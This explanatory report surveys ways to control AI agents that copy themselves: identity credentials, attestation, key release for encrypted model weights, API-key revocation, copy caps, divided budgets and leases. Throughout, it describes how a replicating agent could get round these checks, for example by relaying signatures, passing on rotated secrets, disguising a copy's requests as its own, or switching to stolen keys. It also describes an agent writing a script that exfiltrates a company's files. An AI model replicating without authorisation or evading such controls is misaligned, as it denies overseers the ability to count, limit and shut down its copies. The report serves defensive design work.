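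Hardware-bound keys identify machines better than programs. Two copies on one computer can use the same chip unless the operating system keeps them apart. A copy on another machine can also send each message back to its parent, which has the chip sign it and returns the signature. The remote copy can use the key this way for as long as the parent cooperates, even though the key never leaves the chip.

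Proof of possession protects tokens in a similar way. The issuer writes a public key into the token, and the service accepts the token only from someone who can sign a fresh message with the matching private key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. Each SAGA token contains the public access key of the agent it was issued to, so the receiving agent rejected a stolen token in tests. This protection does not help when the parent also gives its copy the private keys.

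Attestation can show which software a machine is running. The authorisation service sends the machine a random number, and the machine's hardware signs that number together with a fingerprint of the software. The service can then issue a credential for a key that the instance has just created. But two unaltered copies on two approved machines both pass the test. To limit the number of copies, the service has to record each instance it admits and refuse any beyond the limit.

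A machine can also pass off another machine's evidence as its own by forwarding the random number to an approved machine and returning the answer. Sardar (2026) used AI agents as the example in a formal analysis of attestation within TLS connections, and his slides identify such relay attacks as a limit. The general defence is to include something unique to the connection in the signed evidence, so that the evidence is not valid on any other connection.

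A service can also check whether two agents are using the same credential. Requests from Tokyo and Toronto within a minute of each other suggest two instances, although a single agent using a relay server can produce the same pattern. Replacing the secret after each use is more precise. Suppose the parent and copy both hold secret 7. The parent presents it and receives secret 8. When the copy later presents secret 7, the reuse reveals a second holder. It does not show which is the original, so the safe response is to cancel the credential for both.

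Most of these defences were designed to prevent theft, where the owner and the thief work against each other. But a parent that copies itself on purpose can help its copy by forwarding messages for signing, passing on each new secret or making requests on the copy's behalf. The service then receives what looks like legitimate traffic from one unusually busy agent.

### Workload identity in SPIFFE and SPIRE

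Companies that run thousands of programs in data centres already have to give each one an identity. SPIFFE is a framework for doing this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes SPIRE as ready for production use. SPIRE's method resembles the one Farmer and colleagues suggested, in that a trusted machine confirms the identity of the programs running on it.

A SPIRE server signs the certificates, and a helper program on each machine communicates with it. SPIRE calls this helper an agent, but it makes no choices of its own. An operator first gives the server a registration entry for each kind of program, or workload, that should have an identity. As SecureW2's *Workload Identity* explains, the entry contains the identity's name, the properties the program must have and the machines on which it may obtain the identity.

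The server first verifies the machine, using evidence the helper sends at startup about where it is running. This evidence may be, for example, a document from the cloud company that owns the machine, readings from a security chip, or a token from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers. After checking the evidence, the server gives the helper its own certificate.

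Next, the program connects to the helper through a channel that exists only on that machine, without presenting a password or key. According to Evertrust, which sells certificate-management software, the helper instead queries the operating system's kernel to identify the connecting process. It can then look up the user account, the container (the isolated package in which many server programs run) and a fingerprint of the program's files. The helper compares these properties with the registration entries to determine which identity, if any, the program may have.

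If an entry matches, the server signs a short-lived certificate containing the identity. The program shows the certificate to databases and other programs, and proves it has the matching private key. According to the personal blog youngju.dev (2026), the helper renews certificates automatically.

What happens to a copy depends on where it runs and what it brings with it:

| The copy runs | Result |
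|---|---|
| On a machine that the server does not recognise | The machine fails its check, so the copy gets no certificate |
| On a recognised machine that the registration entry does not cover | The copy cannot obtain the parent's identity |
| On a covered machine, but with a different user account or program file from the one required | No entry matches, so the helper refuses |
| On a covered machine, with the same properties as the parent | The copy gets a certificate with the parent's identity |
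| Anywhere, with the parent's current certificate and private key | Services can accept the copy until the certificate expires |

In the first three cases, the copy may still run, but databases and programs that demand a certificate will refuse it.

The fourth case is often what the operator wants. If the operator starts 20 more web servers to handle rising traffic, each should be able to reach the same database without a new approval. A SPIFFE identity therefore usually describes a role, such as "payment server", that many instances can share. This is a weakness if the program is an agent that copies itself, because a copy started inside the parent's container, under the same user account, has the same properties as the parent and can get the same identity.

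An operator who wants to approve each copy can require a property that belongs to only one instance, such as the unique number that Kubernetes gives each group of containers it starts. Someone then has to create a new entry for every copy. The control depends on restricting who can create entries and start containers, because a parent that can do both can authorise its own copies.

The last case repeats the cloned-credential problem. SPIRE normally gives the program both the certificate and its private key, and a program that can read the key can send it elsewhere. Short certificate lifetimes limit how long a stolen key works, but the parent can send the new key each time the helper renews its certificate.

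### Delegation from parent to child

An agent often has a legitimate reason to give part of its work to a copy. If it can do so only by sharing its own credentials, the copy gets all the agent's permissions, and no one can tell from the records which of the two did what. A delegation scheme gives the copy its own key and fewer permissions.

For example, an agent with permission to read and change a company's customer records might need a copy to count customers by country. The copy creates a key pair on its own machine and sends the parent the public key. The parent sends the authorisation service a signed request that includes this key and specifies permission to read the country field for one hour. The service checks that the parent has this permission, records the copy as the parent's child and issues the credential. If every child can receive only permissions that its parent has, no descendant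 can have more permissions than the first agent.

The same rule does not work for quantities. A parent that may make 100 requests could give each of ten children the right to make 100, for a total of 1,000. To prevent this, the service has to divide the parent's allowance among the children or make them all draw on the same one.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes family records of this kind as part of a legal framework for AI agents. The organisation that deploys an agent would set the rules for replication in advance, because agents can copy themselves too quickly for anyone to decide each case. Each copy would be registered as a child entry in its parent's record when it is created, and the records could show which person is responsible for it. SAGA, by contrast, has no way for an agent to register a child, and an unregistered copy can use only its parent's identity.

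The proposal also covers a parent that acts on behalf of an unregistered copy. A component attached to the parent, the "legal interlock", would block the copy's regulated interactions. This works only if the interlock can identify where a request came from. A parent can rewrite the copy's request as its own, and the interlock would then need other evidence that a copy exists. The framework could also require registered agents to report unregistered agents they encounter, and make the responsible person or company liable for what an unregistered copy does.

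OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password, can record a chain of delegation. In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force published an extension that lets a program exchange one token for another. The new token can name the person for whom the work is done, the program now doing it and the programs that handled it before. The standard requires a service to base access decisions on the current program and treat the earlier ones as information only. The list helps someone trace an action afterwards, but it does not by itself restrict a copy whose parent was untrustworthy.

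### Standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering a project to show how companies can apply such standards to AI agents. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), lists OAuth and SPIFFE/SPIRE among the candidates. It also lists SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems, as a possible way to do the same for agents' identities.

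Much of the paper consists of questions to the public. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations. They also ask how to issue and revoke agents' keys, how an agent can prove that it is allowed to take an action, and how to handle agents that act on behalf of someone else.

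None of the questions concerns an agent that creates another agent, but the answers would still matter for copies. If identities are tied to hardware, a copy on a new machine needs a new identity. If identities last for a single task, someone has to decide whether a copy that continues the task can keep its parent's identity. The questions on delegation mostly concern the link between an agent and a human user, so they don't address whether an agent can pass its authority on, or how many times.

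NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper. NIST has since published a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". The page still invites comments and refers to a draft project description as a future step, so NIST has no finished guidance on the subject yet.

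The IETF's SEAT working group is examining how to combine attestation with TLS, and Sardar's analysis of relay attacks is connected with this work. A standard for this could help a service verify what software is at the other end of a connection before issuing a credential. It would not specify whether that software was allowed to copy itself, or how many other instances there should be.

NIST's first effort would cover agents inside organisations, where the operator has more control over the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, helps to explain why this difference matters for copies. When one organisation governs every agent, it can set rules for all of them. No central authority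 does so on the open Internet, and Reid and colleagues include populations of replicating agents among the failures they examine. A company can require every copy of its own agents to have a certificate from its SPIRE server. It can refuse an outside agent that lacks a credential it trusts, but it has no register of how many copies of that agent are running elsewhere.

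## Keeping the code or keys for copying on the service

A copy without credentials can still run and use anything that does not require them. A designer can go further by leaving out a part of the program, so that the copy depends on the authorisation service for it. That part can be the routine that makes further copies, the key to an encrypted program, or a component that never leaves the service.

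### Copying code that stays on the server

Bontchev's example of antivirus software shows how a server can keep the copying routine to itself. He had in mind a company with hundreds or thousands of networked PCs and a virus scanner that came out in a new version about once a month. Technicians who carried each version from PC to PC on a floppy disk would still be busy when the next one arrived. Several antivirus companies therefore sold packages that updated PCs when they logged in to the network. As Bontchev describes it, the process works as follows:

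1. Part of the package watches for logins. When a PC tries to log in, this part asks whether the PC has the scanner, and which version.
2. If the server has a newer version, the package tells the user and offers to install it.
3. If the user refuses, the PC cannot use the network.
4. If the user accepts, another part of the package copies the new files from the server to the PC and restarts it.

The PC receives the scanner, but receives the code that distributes it only if needed. Bontchev mentions this as a way to save disk space and memory. It also keeps the PCs from passing the scanner on, so the number of copies grows only as fast as the servers distribute them. But on a network with several servers, the whole package, including the copying code, can move from one server to the next.

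Leaving out the copying routine does little to stop a person who wants more copies, because the scanner on the PC is otherwise complete and a user can copy its files with an ordinary command. A virus scanner of the 1990s could not write the missing routine itself, but an agent that can write programs and run commands can replace it with a short script. To restrict such an agent, the service has to withhold something the agent cannot easily recreate.

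*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a similar arrangement for physical machines, called the "broadcast architecture". A remote-controlled manipulator with no computer or memory of its own receives instructions one at a time and follows them to build a second manipulator. Repeating this produces many identical manipulators, which the operator can then instruct to build something else. Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe" because the machines cannot act on their own. They argue that, combined with control over the materials the machines need, it almost rules out replication outside a controlled setting. This safety depends on the machines being unable to store their instructions. A computer can normally save a program it receives, so the arrangement offers less protection when applied to software.

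### Keys computed from the environment

Code can also travel encrypted, so that a copy carries everything it needs except the key. *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) proposed agents that search their surroundings for specific data and compute the key from it. The main aim was to hide an agent's purpose from anyone who captured it. In one example, an inventor wants to search a patent database for a smoke detector with a snooze alarm without revealing the idea to the database's owner.

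The same method can lock an agent's copying routine until an authorisation service publishes a secret. It relies on a one-way function H, which turns any data into a short value that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. One of Riordan and Schneier's constructions would work like this:

1. The programmer chooses a secret N and computes K = H(N) and M = H(K), which is the same as H(H(N)).
2. The programmer encrypts the copying routine with the key K and gives N to the authorisation service.
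3. The agent carries the encrypted routine and the value M, but neither N nor K.
4. The agent watches an agreed place, such as a web page or a newsgroup. It applies H twice to each item it finds and compares the result with M.
5. When the service publishes N, the result matches. The agent then computes K = H(N) and decrypts the routine.

Someone who captures the agent before step 5 can read M, but to get K they would have to either reverse H or guess N, applying H twice to each guess and checking whether the result is M. If N is a six-digit code, a computer that tests a million guesses a second can try every possibility in one second. If N is a random 128-bit number, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and testing them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

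Sometimes the secret has to be something that already exists at the destination, such as the name of a computer on a company's network. Such names are easier to guess, so Riordan and Schneier suggest requiring several together. On a network with 1,000 machines, an agent can test all ordered combinations of three names, because there are only a billion. An outsider who has to consider 100 million names worldwide would have to test up to 10²⁴ combinations.

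Publishing N unlocks every agent that carries the matching M, so a service needs a different secret for each agent to approve them one at a time. Even then, an agent needs approval only for the first use of its copying routine, because it can keep the decrypted routine and use it again. An agent that works as intended could delete the routine after each use, but the service cannot verify that it has.

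Riordan and Schneier also describe keys that a server releases only before a deadline. The programmer sends the server a random number R and an expiry time T. The server combines them with its secret S and returns the hash H(S, R, T), which the programmer uses as the encryption key. The agent carries R and T and sends both to the server when it needs the key. The server recomputes the key and returns it only if T has not passed. A companion method releases a key only from a certain date onwards, and a programmer can combine the two to allow decryption during a fixed period. The deadline does not stop an agent that already has the key, because the key never changes and the agent can store it.

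In their most general version, the server runs a small test program and computes the key from the result, so an unexpected result produces a useless key. This is close to an authorisation check, but the test covers only what the server can observe, so it cannot establish what software the receiving machine is running. Riordan and Schneier report no implementation of any of these methods.

### Key release after attestation

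Attestation can help a service decide whether to release a decryption key, as well as whether to issue an identity. AI developers are interested in this mainly for protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up a terabyte. An agent that can write itself a new copying script still cannot reproduce a terabyte of weights from memory.

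The weights can stay encrypted until they reach a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the operating system cannot read its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, gives a reference design:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary storage. A key service holds the key.
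2. The receiving machine fetches the encrypted weights and starts a small program, the loader, inside a TEE.
3. The loader creates a new key pair. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the new public key and fingerprints of the loader and the software it runs on.
4. The loader sends the attestation to the key service, which verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.
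5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key for the weights with the loader's public key and sends it back.
6. The loader recovers the key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and runs the model.

In a common variant, the key for the weights is encrypted with a master key and stored outside the service. The loader sends this encrypted key with its attestation, and the service decrypts the key. The master key never has to leave the service.

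An agent that uses the model can copy the encrypted file to any machine it can reach, but the copy is unreadable on an unapproved machine. *Confidential Inference Systems* treats theft of the encrypted file as likely enough to plan for. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), which concerns models on small devices, likewise assumes that an attacker can easily obtain the encrypted model. In its design, the protected part of the device computes the key from a secret that no other software can read. The device therefore does not have to contact a key service each time, but the owner cannot refuse a particular run.

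*Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for testing the safety of confidential models, ties the encrypted model to a single trusted execution environment (TEE). The program inside the TEE creates a key pair and publishes an attestation of the public key. The developer checks the attestation, then encrypts the model with that key. A second TEE running the same software cannot decrypt the model, because the private key is in the first. If an authorisation service did the same, every approved copy would need its own encrypted package, and the service could count the packages it had made.

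A key service can also keep count by recording each key it releases. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the service to decrypt weights. For particularly dangerous models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a server has to load the weights. An agent that tried to start a copy at any other time would be unable to get a key.

The owner can also lock only part of a model. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) does this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a general model for a particular task. The adapter's owner checks the TEE before releasing the key, and the customer checks it independently before sending any data, so either can refuse. But if the underlying model is freely available, a copy without the adapter still has all of that model's general abilities.

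Some of this technology is already in commercial use. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service that runs models in a protected virtual machine, which customers can check through Intel's attestation service before they send data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a system at an earlier stage of development, in which the weights never leave the loader in readable form and the loader sends the AI chips only programs that the company's build server has signed.

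Developers designed these systems to protect weights from thieves and customers' data from server operators, not to control replication. The same check would still keep an agent from starting its model on an unapproved machine. Like attested identities, it would not limit the number of copies on approved machines unless the service also counted them.

Key release is also limited because the service makes its decision when the model starts. A loader that already has the key can continue after the service withdraws its approval. Anthropic mentions a possible addition that would work more continuously by having the loader run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests or answers.

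### Models that never leave the provider

Many agents consist of a fairly small program that sends text to a model on a provider's servers and acts on the replies. Copying the program may take seconds, but it doesn't copy the model. Each request includes an API key, a credential that identifies the account to charge. A copy can therefore start anywhere, but it can use the model only while the provider accepts its key.

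Providers can restrict who gets access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic offered a new model, Mythos, only to a few organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that the company wanted them to test the model against their products first, because it might help people carry out cyberattacks. An agent built on Mythos could have copied its program to an outsider's computer, but the copy could not have called the model without access through one of those organisations.

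A provider can also withdraw access later by cancelling an API key. The next request then fails for every copy that uses the key, and nobody has to find the machines the copies run on. Cancelling the key takes effect sooner than refusing to release a decryption key, which does nothing to a model that is already running.

After the cancellation, the copies can no longer use the model to interpret what they find or decide what to do next. But their local programs are still running, as is anything the model helped set up, so someone still has to clean the affected machines. Suppose an agent has used the model to write a script that sends a company's new files to an outside server every hour. The script doesn't need the model to run, so it continues after the provider closes the account, and whoever received the earlier files still has them. If the local program contains an ordinary copying routine,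 it can also keep spreading, much as the Morris worm did without any model.

The agent may also find a replacement for the model. Its operator can give it keys for several accounts or providers, and the local program can try them in turn. The agent could also use a key stolen from another customer, or switch to a model whose weights are openly available. A weaker model might make the agent less capable, depending on how difficult its task is.

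As in SAGA, copies that share a credential also share its allowance, and the provider cannot count them. If an account may make 6,000 requests an hour and each copy needs 30, 200 copies can work at full speed. With 400 copies, each gets half the requests it needs, but the limit does not stop any of them from starting. If the key was stolen, cancelling it also cuts off the customer it belongs to.

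### The malicious-host problem

An approved copy has to run on somebody's machine, and the person who controls that machine may be hostile. Mobile-agent researchers call this the malicious-host problem. Farmer and colleagues thought an agent could not safely carry a key because a hostile host could read it.

The host can also alter or delete the agent. In *Security in Large-Scale Open Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, Oey, Warnier and Brazier note that software alone can at best help others detect some kinds of tampering afterwards.

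Encrypting the code protects it on the way to the host, but an ordinary processor can run the code only after decryption. Riordan and Schneier acknowledge that an attacker who has both the agent and the environment that activates it can obtain all its secrets. They add that this is often not a problem, which is reasonable if the aim is to hide an agent's purpose until it reaches its destination. It is a serious problem for gated replication, because the attacker would have both on the approved machine. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a NIST guide since withdrawn as outdated, describes a simple attack in which the host changes the agent to print its decrypted code instead of executing it. The attacker can then run that code on any number of machines without asking for the key again.

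The designs differ in how much an attacker who controls the receiving machine can keep after one authorised run:

| What the service keeps | What the attacker can keep | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The copying routine | A working program | A copying routine, which is easy to replace |
| A key that it publishes for the agent to find | The key and the decrypted code | Nothing |
| A key that it releases only to an attested TEE | The encrypted weights and the model's answers | Readable weights, unless the attacker defeats the TEE |
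| The model itself | The local program, the API key and the model's answers | The model, and any new answers once the provider cancels the key |

In the last two cases, the attacker can use the model while the authorised run lasts and save all its output. With enough output, the attacker might be able to train a model that imitates the original. Neither design prevents this, although the provider or loader can slow it down by limiting the number of requests.

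One way to run a program without letting the host read it is to encrypt a function so that the host can compute with it and return an encrypted result. Jansen and Karygiannis thought the early results were promising in 1999, but *OpenPcc* (2026) finds that cryptographic methods of this kind are still too slow for large language models. *Confidential Inference Systems* also concludes that a model must be fully decrypted to run at a useful speed.

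Another idea is to scramble a program so thoroughly that by the time someone understands it, its secrets are out of date. Jansen and Karygiannis object that nobody can calculate how long the scrambling will protect the program. Scrambling would also suit only short-lived secrets, and model weights can remain valuable for years. A host can also copy and run a scrambled program without understanding it.

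### What trusted hardware leaves open

A TEE reduces the malicious-host problem because the machine's owner can start the loader or switch it off but cannot read its memory by ordinary means. Oey and colleagues consider trusted hardware the most effective protection in principle, but note that it is expensive and that requiring it everywhere would exclude many computers from an open network. An operator who wants to control replication may welcome that exclusion, since it leaves an agent fewer machines on which to start a copy.

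The operator now has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the reliability of an attestation depends on how well the TEE works, whether the list of approved software is up to date, and how trustworthy the manufacturer's attestation system is. A failure in any of these can give an unauthorised party the key.

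Someone who owns the machine has plenty of time to attack the hardware directly. The attacks that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list include inferring secrets from how a program uses the processor's cache, and cold-boot attacks, in which someone with physical access recovers data left in the memory chips. They quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, which aims to make attacks on a trusted execution environment uneconomic or otherwise not worth attempting, rather than impossible. Protection that is adequate for an ordinary business program may not be enough for the weights of a leading AI model, because a thief would spend much more to get them.

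An attacker who can forge attestations can get the key without reading the TEE's memory. A stolen signing key, or certain flaws in the software that separates virtual machines, can let the attacker pass off an ordinary computer as an approved TEE. The key service then follows its rules correctly and sends the key it holds to the attacker.

Even a genuine attestation proves only which loader is running, and that loader may have a flaw. If the owner replaces a faulty version but forgets to remove it from the approved list, an attacker can start the old version on genuine hardware, let it receive the key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack (an enclave is a program protected by a TEE). They recommend letting everyone involved inspect the loader's source code and using a build process that always produces an identical file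 from the same source. Each party can then build the loader and confirm that the approved fingerprint belongs to the code it inspected.

AI models are harder to protect because they usually run on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips separate from the main processor. If such a chip has no TEE of its own, the main processor has to send it the weights in readable form. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that not all these chips fully supported the necessary protections. It planned to rely on its computing providers for physical security in the meantime, which means trusting the host again.

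Newer chips narrow this gap. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each of its Blackwell GPUs during manufacture, and some versions can extend the protection across up to eight GPUs with encrypted links between them. NVIDIA reports that in its own tests, AI models ran at up to 98% of their normal speed with the protection on. *Amulet* (2025) offers a method for devices with unprotected GPUs. The TEE decrypts the weights and disguises them mathematically, the GPU computes with the disguised weights, and the TEE converts the results back. The weights stay secret only if nobody finds a way to undo the disguise.

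The consequences of a failure are hard to reverse. An attacker can save the encrypted weights now and wait years for the key to leak or for someone to find a flaw in the hardware or the encryption. Once the attacker has a decrypted copy, they can run it on any sufficiently powerful computer, and the key service can't stop them by refusing further requests.

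## Limiting the number and lifetime of copies

An authorisation service that checks every request can still approve too many copies, so designers add numerical limits. Some of these limits sound strict but allow unlimited growth.

### Caps, children and generations

Suppose an agent and all its copies each make one new copy an hour. There are 128 agents after seven hours, 256 after eight and 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, after a day. A global cap of 200 stops the growth during the eighth hour. The service needs an up-to-date count every time it receives a request in order to apply the cap.

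A limit on each agent's children does not by itself limit the total number of agents. If every agent may have three children, the first can have 9 grandchildren and 27 great-grandchildren, and the growth can continue indefinitely. Gray, Kotz and colleagues (1998) give a similar example in *D'Agents*, in which an agent creates two children on different machines and each child creates two more. Such a family can overload a network even though there is little activity on each machine.

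A limit on generations alone does not cap the number of agents either, because the first agent could make a million children directly. Applying both limits does cap it. Three children per agent and five generations after the first agent allow 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 agents in all. With *b* children per agent and *g* generations, the maximum is (*b*^(*g*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1), which rises quickly. Allowing a fourth child raises the total from 364 to 1,365, and allowing a sixth generation instead raises it to 1,093.

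These family limits don't need a central count, because each agent can carry its own generation number and its remaining number of children. D'Agents, a mobile-agent system built at Dartmouth College, worked roughly this way. It limited the number of child agents, the depth of the family tree, processor time, elapsed time and the number of moves between machines. An agent started with a small allowance and had to request more from a program called a resource manager. When it moved, it carried a record of its allowances and usage. If it exceeded its allowance for a group of machines, the system terminated it.

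The list is reliable only if every machine updates it correctly, which is a reasonable assumption within one organisation. Gray and colleagues concluded that if the machines do not trust each other, the receiving machine has to ignore the list because the previous machine could have falsified it.

### Divided budgets

A budget can limit the total number of agents, regardless of which agents make the copies. Suppose the first agent receives 200 units, every agent must hold at least one unit to run, and a parent must give each child some of its own units. However the agents divide the units, no more than 200 agents can run at once. An agent with one unit left cannot make a copy without giving up its own right to run.

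If running an agent also uses one unit an hour, the budget limits time as well. It is then enough to run one agent for more than eight days or 200 agents for an hour. A population that doubles hourly uses 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 units in its first seven hours. The remaining 73 units last the 128 agents about 34 minutes if divided equally.

Gray and colleagues at Dartmouth planned a budget of this kind for machines that do not trust each other. An owner would give a new agent a limited amount of electronic cash, which did not have to be worth real money. The agent would pay machines for the resources it used and split its cash with any child agents. When the cash ran out, the agents would return to their home machine, which would give them more or terminate them. The system was still being developed in 1998. Several other mobile-agent projects had similar plans, but as far as Gray and colleagues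 knew, little of this work had been implemented.

The owner of each machine would keep the payments and could spend them on their own agents. The budget therefore limits a family of agents only if its owner does not keep adding money. Gray and colleagues required that no user be able to build up an arbitrarily large supply of money quickly. An agent that can earn money and spend it on copies has no fixed budget.

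### Spending a copying right twice

A parent can copy a token as easily as the rest of its memory. It could give one signed token worth 50 units to four children, who would then appear to have 200 units between them.

To prevent this, each token needs a serial number that someone can record when the token is spent. A parent that wants to share its budget would proceed as follows:

1. The parent sends its 50-unit token to the authorisation service.
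2. The service verifies the signature and looks up the serial number in its record.
3. If the token is unspent, the service marks it as spent and issues two new tokens, for example one worth 30 units for the parent and one worth 20 for the child.
4. If anyone presents the old token again, the service refuses it.

The service has to look up the number and mark it as spent in a single operation. Otherwise two requests that arrive at the same moment could both succeed.

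The need for this record is the strongest argument for a central service. A receiving machine can check a signature, an expiry time and a code fingerprint without help, but not whether another machine accepted the same token a second earlier. If 40 machines each keep their own record, a parent can use one token 40 times. In the plan for D'Agents, banks would do the counting, so the machines would have to trust the banks but not each other.

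A designer can avoid a shared record by giving each site a fixed quota of copies. If ten sites each receive a quota of 20, each site can count its own copies, and the total cannot exceed 200. But one site may run out while others have quota to spare, and moving quota between sites requires a record that both trust. Some electronic-cash systems accept payments offline and, when the coins reach the bank, identify anyone who spent the same coin twice. For copying rights, detection after the fact is often too late, because the extra copy is already running.

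A distributed ledger would spread the record over many computers with different operators. The computers agree on the order of entries, so if a parent spends one token twice, they accept the first transaction and reject the other. No single operator could then secretly issue extra units, and the record would survive the loss of some of the computers. The agents would still depend on a shared record, and each division of a budget would have to wait for the computers to agree, which takes from less than a second to about an hour, depending on the ledger. Cancelling a copying right could also become harder, because many ledgers prevent any one party from changing an entry. The designer would therefore have to include a cancellation rule from the start.

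A ledger and a central service both count units, not the programs that are running, so neither records a copy that starts without spending a unit.

### Telescript's permits

Telescript, General Magic's language and system for mobile agents, had a form of divided budget in the 1990s. Gray and colleagues call it the first commercial mobile-agent system. According to the *Telescript Language Reference* (1995), each agent had permits that controlled its actions and resource use. A permit could allow or forbid an agent to travel, send clones of itself to other places, or create new agents. It could also set a maximum age in seconds, a maximum size, and an allowance of "teleclicks", the unit in which the system charged for services. A 1994 mailing-list message, *Info on Telescript*, describes secure permits as crucial for stopping agents from cloning themselves until they exhausted a machine's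 resources.

A new agent's permit could not exceed its creator's. According to *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996), agents could grant only capabilities they had themselves and had to share their allowance with the agents they created. The system deducted a new agent's allowance from what its creator had left, and the allowance could not exceed that amount. An agent with 1,000 teleclicks that gave 400 to a new agent kept 600.

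The rule had two gaps. A permit could grant unlimited teleclicks, leaving nothing to divide. The maximum age was also not divided, because the system measured each agent's age from its own creation. An agent with a one-hour limit could create a child in its last minute, and the child could have a full hour. A chain of such agents could continue until the teleclicks ran out, or indefinitely if the allowance was unlimited.

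The rules for clones are less clear. The manual gives the deduction rule for any newly constructed agent, and its description of cloning adds only that a clone's permits may differ from the original's. The deduction presumably applied to clones too, since cloning constructs a new agent.

The operator of a region, which is a group of machines, could impose a further permit on an agent, and so could each place the agent visited. For each capability, the lowest of the agent's permits applied. The system blocked actions that a permit did not allow, and destroyed an agent that exceeded its permitted age, size or allowance. White's sample shopping agent therefore uses at most 90% of its time and allowance while it shops, and keeps 10% for the journey home. A region could also control the number of agents of a given kind that programs created there.

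Telescript had no equivalent of the bank that Gray and colleagues planned. Its designers assumed that every machine was trustworthy, so a limit that applied across several machines was just a counter that went down as the agent travelled. A dishonest machine could have reset the counter or started the same agent twice. According to the manual, a trip between honest machines could also, in rare cases, duplicate an agent by accident. The duplicate would presumably have had as many teleclicks as the original. The system could mark an agent as a possible duplicate, but the mark did not show whether a second one existed. General Magic later sold Telescript as part of a web-server package and then withdrew it from the market.

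### Leases

With a cap on running copies, the service must detect when a copy has stopped so that another can take its place. A crashed copy cannot report that it has stopped, and a copy that loses its network connection looks the same from outside. Leases solve this by giving each authorisation an end date.

In *Leases*, Cary Gray and David Cheriton (1989) proposed leases for workstations that keep temporary copies of files from a server. In their example, a workstation fetches a text-formatting program and receives a ten-second lease on the file. If the user runs the program again five seconds later, the workstation can use its copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it has to check with the server before using the copy again. If someone wants to install a new version, the server first requests approval from every leaseholder. If a leaseholder does not respond, the server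 waits for its lease to expire, which takes at most ten seconds.

An authorisation service can grant permission to run as a lease. If a copy with a ten-minute lease stops answering, the service can wait until the lease expires and then give its place to another copy. SAGA's access tokens limit an agent's messages in a similar way, with both an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.

Leases also help a service recover if it loses its records in a crash. For one full lease period, it can renew valid leases but refuse to start new copies. By the end of that period, every copy that follows the rules has either renewed its lease or stopped, so the service has a complete list again.

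A lease does not limit the total number of copies over time. The runaway worm at Xerox PARC evaded its size limit because each machine crashed before the worm could count it. If a service had counted each copy from the moment it granted a ten-minute lease, a cap of 200 would have limited the damage to 200 machines in the first ten minutes. But the leases on the crashed machines would then have expired, and the service could have authorised another 200. At that rate, the worm could have crashed 1,200 machines in an hour without exceeding the cap. The service therefore also needs a daily limit on the number of new copies it authorises.

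Gray and Cheriton point out that leases depend on accurate clocks. A workstation with a slow clock may continue to use a lease that has expired by the server's clock. An owner can slow the clock deliberately to keep a copy running, so a lease is more reliable if a service that the copy needs, such as a database, checks the expiry time against its own clock.

### Choosing the length of a lease

Suppose 10,000 copies have ten-minute leases, each copy renews its lease when it expires, and the renewals are evenly spread. The service that renews the leases receives about 17 requests a second (10,000 / 600). If it stops renewing them, every copy that follows the rules stops within ten minutes, and after five minutes on average. But if the service fails for five minutes, about 5,000 copies stop unintentionally because their leases expire during the failure.

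Shorter leases make revocation faster, but they increase the number of requests and the damage from an outage. Copies can survive short outages by renewing early, for example halfway through the lease. The table shows the effect of these choices for 10,000 copies:

| Lease | Time of renewal | Requests per second | Longest delay before a revoked copy stops | Copies that stop in a five-minute outage |
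|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | At expiry | 3 | 1 hour | About 8% |
| 10 minutes | At expiry | 17 | 10 minutes | About half |
| 10 minutes | After 5 minutes | 33 | 10 minutes | Almost none |
| 2 minutes | At expiry | 83 | 2 minutes | All |
| 2 minutes | After 1 minute | 167 | 2 minutes | All |

With 10-minute leases, early renewal doubles the number of requests. The longest delay after revocation remains 10 minutes, because some copies will have renewed just beforehand, but the average rises from 5 to 7.5 minutes.

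If a lease lasts *L* minutes and the copies renew it every *e* minutes, every copy can survive an outage shorter than *L* − *e* minutes, and a revoked copy can keep running for up to *L* minutes. An operator who wants all copies to survive a one-hour outage therefore has to accept that a revoked copy may run for more than an hour. Renewing more often narrows the gap between these two limits, but the maximum revocation delay is never shorter than the longest outage that all copies can survive.

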